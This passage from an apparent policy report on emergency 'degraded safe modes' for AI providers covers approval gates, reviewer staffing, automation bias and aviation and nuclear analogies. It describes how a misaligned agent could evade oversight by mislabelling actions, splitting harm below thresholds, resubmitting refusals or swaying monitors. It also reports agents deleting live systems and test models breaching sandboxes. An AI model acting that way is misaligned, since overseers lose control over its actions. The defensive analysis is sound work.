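OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns. On 7 August, after tests of the unreleased Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones in September.

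This is a good order for a degraded safe mode too: stop everything that can reach the outside world, restore a narrow path that most users need, and require every other use to qualify separately. OpenAI reports great cost and delays from doing this, and estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. A company can ask its own researchers to wait for weeks but could hardly ask the same of a hospital, which is one reason to set up and test the narrow path in advance.

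The pause also came late. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI staff had noticed in late May that models under test were using a security flaw to get onto the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. They had the power to stop it, so a better switch would not have helped.

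### Agents that customers build themselves

The largest gap is that a provider's switches control only its own tools. A customer can turn a plain model into an agent with a short program that runs the model's commands on the customer's own computers. Srinivasan and colleagues released software of this kind, magelab, which lets a user set up a team of agents in a single file. Customers can also combine agents built by different companies, using software from OpenAI and Google that Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes in a law-journal blog post.

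The provider sees all this only as a series of requests for text. It can reject requests that use the API's standard format for describing tools, which would stop many customers' agents at once. This would also break harmless software that uses the same format, for example to look up a delivery date. A determined developer could get round the ban by describing the tools in ordinary prose and writing a program to find the commands in the model's answers.

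The provider can make this harder by looking for accounts that send hundreds of requests in a row, each containing the result of the last command, and limiting their requests. Its contracts can also require business customers to build a kill switch into their agents and rehearse using it. A customer who wants to keep an agent running through an emergency may evade the limits or ignore the contract, and the provider may not find out in time.

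Replacing the model does affect these agents. A customer's program may keep running whatever commands it receives, but those commands will now come from the fallback model. When the threat is misalignment, a provider with many such customers should therefore withdraw the suspect model from the API completely, even if it has already switched off every agentic function in its own products.

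## Requiring human approval for consequential actions

Some agentic functions are too important to switch off even in an emergency. A hospital may rely on an agent to order blood tests, and a manufacturer may use one to pay suppliers. The provider can leave these functions on if a person has to approve each consequential action before it happens. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning points out that nobody could approve every action, because an agent can take hundreds in one task. The provider and its customers therefore have to agree beforehand which actions need approval.

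### Which actions need approval

Privilege, meaning the special access that an action requires or grants, is a useful test to add to those of reversibility, size of effect and reach beyond the user's own workspace. When an agent gives itself access to a company's payroll, the action might pass the other tests because no money has moved yet, but refusing it would prevent whatever the agent might do with that access. GARP, an association of risk managers, argues that a system able to widen its own permissions is not under human command, "however many approval screens surround it".

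Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. A company can recover a deleted file if it has a backup that the agent can't also delete. A hospital can cancel a blood test until a nurse takes the sample. Nobody can reliably take back an email to an outsider.

The table shows one possible division.

| Area | No approval | One approver | Two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Save a draft | Write to one person outside the company | Write to every customer; forward a mailbox to an outside address |
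| Payments | Prepare a payment | Pay a known supplier up to a set limit | Pay more than the limit; change a supplier's bank details |
| Code deployment | Edit a separate copy and run tests | Add a change to the shared code | Change a live system that customers use; grant access rights |
| Hospital orders | Draft an order for a doctor | Order a routine blood test | Order a high-risk drug; override an allergy warning |

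An agent may use the same email tool for a harmless note and for a message to every customer, so the software that decides which actions need approval has to check details such as the recipients or the amount of a payment, as well as the name of the tool. It should apply fixed rules rather than let the model decide which of its own actions are consequential, because a misaligned model could label a dangerous action as routine. Any action that the rules don't cover should wait for approval.

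### How an approval gate works

Suppose an agent at a hospital proposes to pay a supplier £18,400 for syringes. It submits the payment in a fixed format that gives the recipient, the account number and the amount. The software finds that the payment needs approval and freezes it. If the agent then changes any detail, the software treats the payment as a new proposal.

Freezing the action works only if the agent has no other way to carry it out. A separate program, not the agent, should hold the key to the hospital's bank account and use it only for approved payments. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends requiring human approval before code changes are merged into a protected version, and running agents in sandboxes that prevent them from changing that version directly.

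The approver then sees the payment itself, with evidence that did not come from the model. The software can fetch the supplier's invoice, the delivery record and the bank details already on file. With the bank details, the approver can spot a new account number even if the model's summary describes the payment as routine. For a code change, the evidence would be test results and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. For a drug order, it would be the patient's weight, allergies and current prescriptions, taken directly from the medical record.

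An independent source can also be wrong. Amazon said that in one incident in March 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who checked the advice against the same wiki might have found nothing wrong with it.

Approval covers only the exact action that the approver saw. The software can compute a fingerprint of the action, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and store it with the approver's name and an expiry time. Just before carrying out the action, it computes the fingerprint again and stops if the two differ. An agent therefore can't get approval for a payment to one account and then send the money to another. Approvals expire because circumstances change. A drug order that was correct at nine in the morning may be dangerous by noon if another doctor has prescribed something that interacts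 with it, so the software should also recheck such facts before acting.

The payment then goes through only once. A unique key, of the kind Nowaczyk recommends, lets the bank ignore a duplicate if the connection fails and the software tries again. The software records the proposal, the evidence, the approver, the time and the result in a log that the agent can't edit. If the approver refuses or doesn't reply in time, the payment isn't made. The software should also limit how often an agent can resubmit a refused action, or the agent could keep asking until a tired approver agreed.

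### Approving a plan or each step

A person can approve a whole plan in advance or approve each step as it comes up. Approving a plan takes less time and shows the approver where the work is heading, but the agent fills in many of the details later. In a December 2025 case reported by the Financial Times and summarised by Particle News, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, fix a problem in a live system. Kiro deleted the system's environment and rebuilt it, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame, but the case still shows that a vague instruction to repair something can cover actions, such as a deletion, that the engineer may not have meant to approve.

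Someone who approves each step separately can miss the steps' combined effect. To leak patient records, an agent could copy them into a report, save the report in a shared folder and, a day later, change the folder's settings so that outsiders can read it. Each step might look ordinary. An agent could also keep every action below the threshold at which approval is required. Suppose payments under £1,000 need no approval, and a company has 50 agents that can each make 20 payments a day. Together they could pay out almost £1 million a day without human approval.

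Running totals would prevent much of this. If the company capped unapproved payments at £20,000 a day across all 50 agents, the software would hold further payments until a person had looked at the whole pattern. For the shared folder, the software can check what outsiders could read after the change, much as the Simplex architecture checks the state a command would lead to. But totals would miss some harm. Several small code changes might together open a security hole, and an agent could get around a daily cap by waiting for the total to reset.

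The safest arrangement combines the two kinds of approval. A person approves a plan with firm limits, such as which systems the agent may touch, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The gate still holds every consequential step within that plan for approval and shows the approver the related earlier steps.

### Who should approve

The user knows best what the agent was supposed to do, and can often decide in seconds. But the user may not understand a technical action, and is the wrong person to approve actions if the threat is misuse.

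The company that deploys the agent can appoint approvers with the right expertise, such as a pharmacist for drug orders. It knows its own rules and is usually responsible for the result. But it may want the work done quickly, and it sees only its own agents. A strange payment might look like an isolated mistake to one company when a hundred others have had the same one that morning.

The provider is best placed to notice a pattern across customers, and knows most about the fault that caused the emergency. But its staff can't tell whether a particular patient needs a particular drug, and many customers would object to letting them see medical or financial records. The deploying company is therefore the best approver for most actions. The provider should watch for such patterns and should keep the power to block a whole class of actions.

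Requiring two people to approve an action protects against one person's mistake or dishonesty, provided they decide independently. If each approver misses 20% of harmful actions and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second trusts the first, they will still miss 20%. Each should therefore see the evidence without seeing the other's decision. A second approver also blocks more harmless work. If each wrongly refuses 5% of harmless actions, almost 10% will fail to get both approvals.

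### Amazon's rules for code changes

Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, already needed sign-off from two people before it could normally push changes when the December outage happened, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. But it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, and employees told reporters that the changes went through without a second person's approval. Amazon says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with a manual action. Even on Amazon's account, an approval rule is of little use if the agent's permissions let it bypass the rule.

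Amazon then required peer review for access to live production systems. The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

After outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Proceed with caution* that Amazon denied requiring this. The company also said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. The widely reported rule is therefore unconfirmed.

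NDTV describes a different measure, based on a Business Insider report about Amazon's internal documents. For 90 days, engineers had to have two people review any code change to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. They also had to use a formal tool for documentation and approval. Treadwell called these temporary practices "controlled friction". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC also found this phrase in internal documents. Amazon's denial does not necessarily contradict these reports, because the rule applied to every change to certain systems, not specifically to engineers who use AI.

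A rule that depends on what a change could break also suits a degraded safe mode better, because reviewers can look up which system a change affects but may not be able to tell how much of it came from AI. The outages support this rule too if the reported figures are right, because skipping approval led to far more lost orders than the AI tool did. NDTV reports that an incident on 2 March, partly triggered by Amazon's AI tool Q, led to about 120,000 lost orders. Another on 5 March led to 6.3 million after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

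### Agent products and Microsoft's code of conduct

Several agent products already have some form of approval. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes how to add human confirmation to agents that businesses build on Amazon's platform. Microsoft offers the Agent Control Specification, which IT Brief UK describes as a tool for setting controls while an agent works. A provider could build a degraded safe mode on such features, but would have to stop customers from turning them off.

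On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

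A model that followed this code would accept an approver's refusal. But a degraded safe mode is for times when the provider doubts that its model follows such rules, so the approval gate has to work without the model's cooperation. The code also binds only Microsoft's own models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*.

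Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that requiring a person to approve every action fails because people stop paying attention. The Next Web reports that Microsoft, Google and IBM agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has stressed another form of human control, in which an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

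The ability to stop a model is a useful addition to human approval but a poor substitute for it. If people can only stop the model, a harmful payment goes through unless somebody notices it in time, whereas an approval requirement blocks the payment until somebody agrees to it.

### How many approvers the mode needs

The number of people who must be on duty depends on how many actions arrive, how long each review takes and how much of their time approvers can spend on reviews:

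$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{actions per hour} \times \text{minutes each}}{60 \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of working time that goes into reviews. It has to be below 100% because people take breaks and actions arrive unevenly. If a provider's customers generate 10,000 consequential actions an hour, each review takes 4 minutes and utilisation is 80%, the mode needs about 833 people on duty:

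$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 4}{60 \times 0.8} \approx 833$$

Keeping 833 reviewers on duty day and night would take about 4,000 staff, each working 35 hours a week. They could handle an average hour but not a busy one, because 833 people working without a pause could review only about 12,500 actions an hour. If 15,000 arrived each hour, the queue would grow by 2,500 an hour.

The provider can reduce these numbers by raising the approval threshold, grouping similar actions into batches or reviewing a random sample. The table uses the same 10,000 actions and 80% utilisation. The review times for the threshold and for batches are assumptions.

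| Policy | Reviews per hour | Minutes each | People on duty | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver for every action | 10,000 | 4 | 833 | Speed |
| Two approvers for every action | 20,000 | 4 | 1,667 | More speed, and some harmless work |
| Only the most consequential 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 208 | Any check on the other 90% |
| Batches of 20 similar actions | 500 | 10 | 104 | Close attention to each action |
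| A random 5% | 500 | 4 | 42 | Prevention in most cases |

In this example, a higher threshold cuts the number of reviews by 90% but the number of reviewers needed by only 75%, because the remaining actions are the difficult ones. A higher threshold also gives a misaligned agent more room to split harm into small actions that fall below it, so it needs to be combined with running totals.

Approving actions in batches works well when the actions are nearly identical, such as refunds of the same amount after a cancelled concert. But with a batch of 20, approvers spend only 30 seconds on each action, and one careless decision releases them all. The software should take anything unusual out of the batch, such as a refund to a new account.

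If approvers review a random 5% of actions, they have at most a 5% chance of stopping any single harmful one. They are more likely to discover a repeated fault. If an agent makes the same harmful mistake 20 times, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one lands in the sample, but most of the others will probably have gone through by then. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to monitor small, reversible actions, but it does little to prevent a single disastrous one.

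A provider could combine these methods by sending the most consequential 10% of actions to approvers and sampling 5% of the rest, which would take about 246 people. Few providers could find hundreds of qualified reviewers overnight, so a provider could instead leave the work to its customers. If the 10,000 actions came from 2,500 companies, each would have four an hour to review, which would take about a third of one person's time. Most companies could manage that for a few days.

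## How reliably human approvers catch harmful actions

A company with enough approvers still needs them to notice harmful actions, and people who supervise coding agents rarely refuse a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

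Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that approvers are careless. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through a coding session, the software showed each tester a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

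Anthropic published these results to promote an automated classifier that replaces most permission requests. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so programmers might do better in real work, but they would have to do several times better before anyone could rely on them. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

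A provider can't simply replace its approvers with the classifier, because the classifier is itself an AI model and may come under suspicion in the same emergency. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Users review larger decisions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Many users also avoid individual requests. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had set up a rule that let some commands through automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

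### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing problems when it gave no alert and following its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

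Professionals also overtrust automated systems. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate, as Green recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output have not removed the bias. Explanations sometimes make it worse by increasing people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

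People can also overrule a system too often. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. A company therefore needs to know how many harmful actions its approvers stop and how many harmless ones they block, because their overall refusal rate doesn't separate the two.

### Rare harm and false alarms

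People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images of artificial luggage for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

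Extremely rare targets are even harder to spot. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport-security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reading a proposed payment is different from searching an image, so these rates won't carry over exactly. But harmful actions by an agent may well be rarer than the rarest items in the game.

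Suppose approvers review a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. If they catch 70% of the harmful ones, they stop 70 and let 30 through. If they also wrongly reject 2% of the 999,900 harmless actions, they block 19,998 of those. The share of their rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{70}{70+19{,}998} \approx 0.35\%$$

About 286 of every 287 rejections would therefore be mistakes. Customers would complain about delayed orders, and approvers could easily learn to ignore their suspicions. A catch rate of 70% is also generous compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved. At their rate, about 86 of the 100 harmful actions would get through.

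The company can improve these odds by sending approvers fewer harmless actions. Suppose fixed rules release 99% of the harmless actions without review and send the rest, along with all the harmful ones, to approvers. Approvers with the same error rates would then wrongly reject only about 200 actions, and 26% of their rejections would be correct. Harmful actions would also make up about 1% of what they saw instead of 0.01%, which might help them notice more. But the rules could also release harmful actions. If they released 10 of the 100, 37 would get through instead of 30.

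### Code review at twice the volume

Approvers may also check less carefully as their workload grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

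The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which they left written comments fell from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved twice as many without comment. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

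The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the revert rate is a poor measure of how well people reviewed the code, because developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. A security hole could go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They found no sign of this, but could not tell whether a fix was for the same code.

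Even if quality did hold up, human review may not be the reason. The AI-written code may have had few faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught them. If the AI reviewers caught them, the company would be vulnerable in an emergency in which it no longer trusted those reviewers, because it would have to rely on people who were already approving many changes without comment.

Review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, the share of pull requests that received a human review in a typical period was 8.1 percentage points lower when AI had helped to write them. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The rate for changes made without AI had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 level.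 In open-source projects, most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without any explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

### Failures that an approval step would miss

An attentive approver can stop only what the approval step covers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure and identifies four ways an approval step can fail. The agent may skip the step, or the operation that matters may not require approval. The agent may inherit the authority of the person whose approval it was supposed to need, as Kiro did at Amazon, according to the paper. The approver may also start approving requests without properly checking them.

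Someone tricked a financial firm's agent, which had no approval step, into exporting 45,000 customer records by describing the request as routine administration. A human approver might have stopped the export if they had seen where the data was going. Approval would probably have helped less in other incidents.

| Incident | Why approval might have failed | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| An agent from Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked; more than 170 apps went out with the flaw | The code looked finished | A test that tries to log in as an outsider |
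| Claude Cowork deleted about 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop | The user wanted the tidying but couldn't see which files would go | A list of files, and a way to restore them |
| A coding agent deleted the company PocketOS's live database and backups in about nine seconds | Its key was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletion | Narrower keys and separate backups |
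| An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list | The action may have looked like a harmless test | A practice copy of the system |
| Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references | The AI had produced text and taken no action | Checking every reference |

In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person was directing the AI system or taking part at every step, so human involvement alone is weak protection. The incidents come from two databases of publicly reported cases, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is in practice. They also don't measure how often approval works, because faults that approvers catch in time rarely become news.

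### Loss of skill and sudden handover

An approver must be able to tell a good action from a bad one, and people lose that ability if an agent does the work for long enough. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check the machine. The operator gets little practice at the task but must take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases. People are also bad at monitoring a system that almost never goes wrong.

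Air France flight 447 is the best-known example. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night and high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The sensors worked again within about a minute and a stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never understood what was happening. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

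People can also stop paying attention long before the machine fails. Wang and colleagues cite a fatal Tesla crash whose driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On that drive, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

An approver usually has more time than a pilot, because a payment can stay frozen while someone investigates. But a degraded safe mode also hands control to people suddenly. A pharmacist who hasn't ordered stock by hand for two years may no longer remember what a normal order looks like, and would have to start approving orders the day the emergency began. Companies that rely on agents should have their future approvers do some of the work without AI every month, including difficult cases.

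### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green argues that a weak approval rule can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The rules still make a flawed system look acceptable, so governments adopt algorithms they ought to repair or reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the decision, although the agency's leaders chose the system.

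One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. Green objects that the court praised such tools as accurate while warning that they might be wrong, and left each judge to reconcile the two. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova that fits his argument. It found that putting a person in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may lower accuracy.

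A provider could misuse sign-off in the same way. It might keep a suspect model in service when it should withdraw it, reasoning that people approve the model's actions. If a hospital pharmacist then approved a bad order, the provider could blame the pharmacist.

Several points weaken this objection. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises the assumptions behind oversight rules but still treats oversight as a necessary safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the European Union's law does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. If those are important causes, companies can improve sign-off by changing how approvers work. Green himself cites an evaluation which found that staff could override many of the errors made by a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

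How well sign-off works also depends on the type of decision. Many of Green's examples concern predictions about what a person will do, which nobody can check at the time. But an approver can compare an account number with an invoice in seconds, so sign-off should work better for such checks than for a large code change or a complicated drug order.

Green would let governments keep using algorithms with human oversight, but only if agencies first justify using each algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. A provider could apply the evidence requirement by measuring, in a rehearsal, what share of harmful actions its approvers catch. If they catch too few of some type, the provider should switch off the function involved or find a safer way to run it.

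### Remedies for inattention

Planting test cases is the best-supported method. The approver occasionally sees a fake harmful action, which the software would never carry out even if approved, and learns afterwards whether they caught it. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, planted cases raised the share of real targets students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. In another, every planted case contained the same letter, and students became no better at finding the other one. Approvers at a hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore get no better at noticing leaked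 records.

Planted cases also take up time. They made up a quarter of what the students saw, and at that ratio a company with 10,000 real actions an hour would have to add about 3,300 fake ones. Nobody knows whether far fewer would work as well. Results for related methods are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Even if planted cases don't make approvers more attentive, they let a company measure how many harmful actions its approvers catch, which is hard to learn from real work.

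The evidence for rotating approvers is indirect. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that shorter shifts would help. But even at the start of a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so rotation can solve only part of the problem.

Tests on an AI reviewer offer some support for independent summaries. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included those messages and the agent's tool results, the classifier did worse on cases in which Claude had overstepped. People may react the same way, since explanations can increase their trust in bad advice. Until someone tests this on human approvers, hiding the agent's reasons from them is safer.

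According to Becker and colleagues, the rare-target effect persisted when people were made to wait before answering, and also when they were shown which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some misses to a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly, so a delay after approval may be more useful. For example, if the software held each approved payment for a minute, an approver who had clicked too fast could still withdraw the approval.

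## Rules agreed in advance for entering, staying in and leaving the mode

Measuring how many harmful actions approvers catch is of little use unless the company has already decided what rate is too low and what happens if the rate falls that far. In an emergency, the people who must decide whether to restrict a model will be dealing with worried customers and incomplete evidence, and will have a financial interest in calling the emergency a false alarm. Airlines and nuclear plants face similar pressure when equipment breaks, and both work under written rules that set in advance what may stay broken, for how long and under what restrictions.

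### Minimum equipment lists

An airliner is legally fit to fly only if all the equipment that affects its airworthiness works. Under that rule alone, a broken landing light would ground a plane that flies only by day, so a minimum equipment list allows exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the American system in its guidance *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). Each type of aircraft has a master list, from which each airline writes its own. The airline's list may be stricter but never looser, and an FAA inspector has to approve it. Any airworthiness item that is not on the list must work, so the list doesn't need to mention essential equipment such as engines.

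EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), from the European aviation regulator, shows each entry in five columns: the item, its repair category, how many the plane has, how many must work before departure, and any conditions. The category sets the deadline for repair. In the United States, the deadline is 3 days for category B, 10 for C and 120 for D, while each category A entry has its own. The day of discovery doesn't count, so an airline that records a category B fault on 26 January has until the end of 29 January to repair it.

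An airline can extend a category B or C deadline once on its own authority, but should notify the FAA within 24 hours. Further extensions need the FAA's approval, and none may be longer than the original interval. The FAA can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it.

Many entries also require a procedure. An "M" marks a maintenance task that someone must complete before the flight, and an "O" marks a change in how the crew or dispatchers operate. If the satellite navigation is broken, for example, the dispatcher may have to plan a route along fixed airways. The airline has to spell out the procedure, so the FAA can't approve an entry that allows a fault "provided procedures do not require its use". An AI provider's rules should be equally specific, because an engineer couldn't work out what to switch off from an instruction like "use agents with caution".

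The list applies only until the plane begins its take-off. If something fails in the air, the crew use the flight manual and emergency checklists. Unlike a plane waiting at the gate, an AI service always has thousands of tasks in progress, so its provider needs one rule for refusing new tasks and another for stopping or finishing those already running.

### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 about to leave Madrid noticed that the air temperature probe was overheating. CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft* (2022), the Spanish accident investigators' report, describes what happened. The crew returned to the stand, where technicians found that the probe's heater was on. A technician and his supervisor both checked the minimum equipment list, which allowed the plane to fly without the heater if no icing was forecast. With the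 captain's agreement, the technician disconnected the heater by pulling its circuit breaker, and he logged a category C repair. Spanair had authorised a replacement aircraft, but the crew had decided to wait for the technicians' assessment.

The pilots then forgot to extend the flaps, which a plane needs to lift off safely at normal take-off speed. They skipped the flap check because the captain asked for taxi clearance just as they reached it. An alarm should have warned them during the take-off run, but it did not sound. The plane stalled within seconds of leaving the ground. The crew failed to recognise the stall and made it worse, according to Lacagnina (2012). Of the 172 people on board, 154 died.

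On the ground, the heater should have been off and the alarm on. GCS Safety's *Safety Sense* (2020) explains that one relay, which detects whether the plane is on the ground, controls both. Investigators could not reliably establish why the alarm failed, but they found many earlier cases in the worldwide MD-80 fleet in which a faulty heater coincided with a failed alarm. The list did not require anyone to test the alarm before the plane left with its heater disconnected. Investigators recommended that the European regulator issue guidance on the need to find the source of a fault before using the list.

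An AI provider could make the same mistake. Suppose a model sends customer data to an unknown address through its email tool. The provider switches off the tool, the leak stops, and the incident looks closed. But if the cause is in the model rather than the tool, the model may also be writing security holes into customers' code. Each of the provider's rules should therefore name what else the same cause could have damaged and require a test of it.

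The Spanish recommendation is hard to apply at the start of an AI emergency, because finding the cause may take weeks. A provider can instead restrict the service as if the emergency had the worst plausible cause, and restore normal service only once it knows the actual cause.

### Technical specifications for nuclear reactors

A US nuclear reactor runs under technical specifications that include limiting conditions for operation, which are minimum requirements such as having certain pumps working. If the reactor no longer meets a condition, federal regulations require the operator to shut it down or take another remedial action that the specifications permit. *Westinghouse STS*, a standard set of specifications from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the required actions for each failure to meet a condition and a completion time for each action.

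In one of its examples, a pump fails and the operator has seven days to repair it. If the operator misses that deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby within 6 hours, with the chain reaction stopped but the cooling water still very hot. It must be in cold shutdown within 36 hours, with the water below about 93°C. Both limits are counted from the missed deadline, so reaching hot standby early leaves more time for cooling.

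If a second pump fails during the repair, no entry in the example covers the situation, so a default rule applies. The operator must begin a shutdown within 1 hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, an intermediate stage within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. If the operator repairs one of the pumps before the shutdown is complete, the shutdown can stop, but the time that has passed still counts toward the first pump's time limit.

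Several other details would suit an AI service:

- An operator could alternate between two faults, fixing each just in time, and never meet the full requirement. The NRC therefore requires plants to limit the total time.
- Failing to test equipment on schedule counts as not meeting the condition, although the operator may get at least 24 hours to carry out a test that it reasonably expects to pass.
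- Equipment that the operator has declared out of order may return to service solely for tests of whether it, or other equipment, works.

The rule for starting the clock is less suitable for AI. The clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator decides that the reactor doesn't meet a condition. An AI company with a similar rule could delay the start by arguing about whether an alert was real, so its clock should start with the alert.

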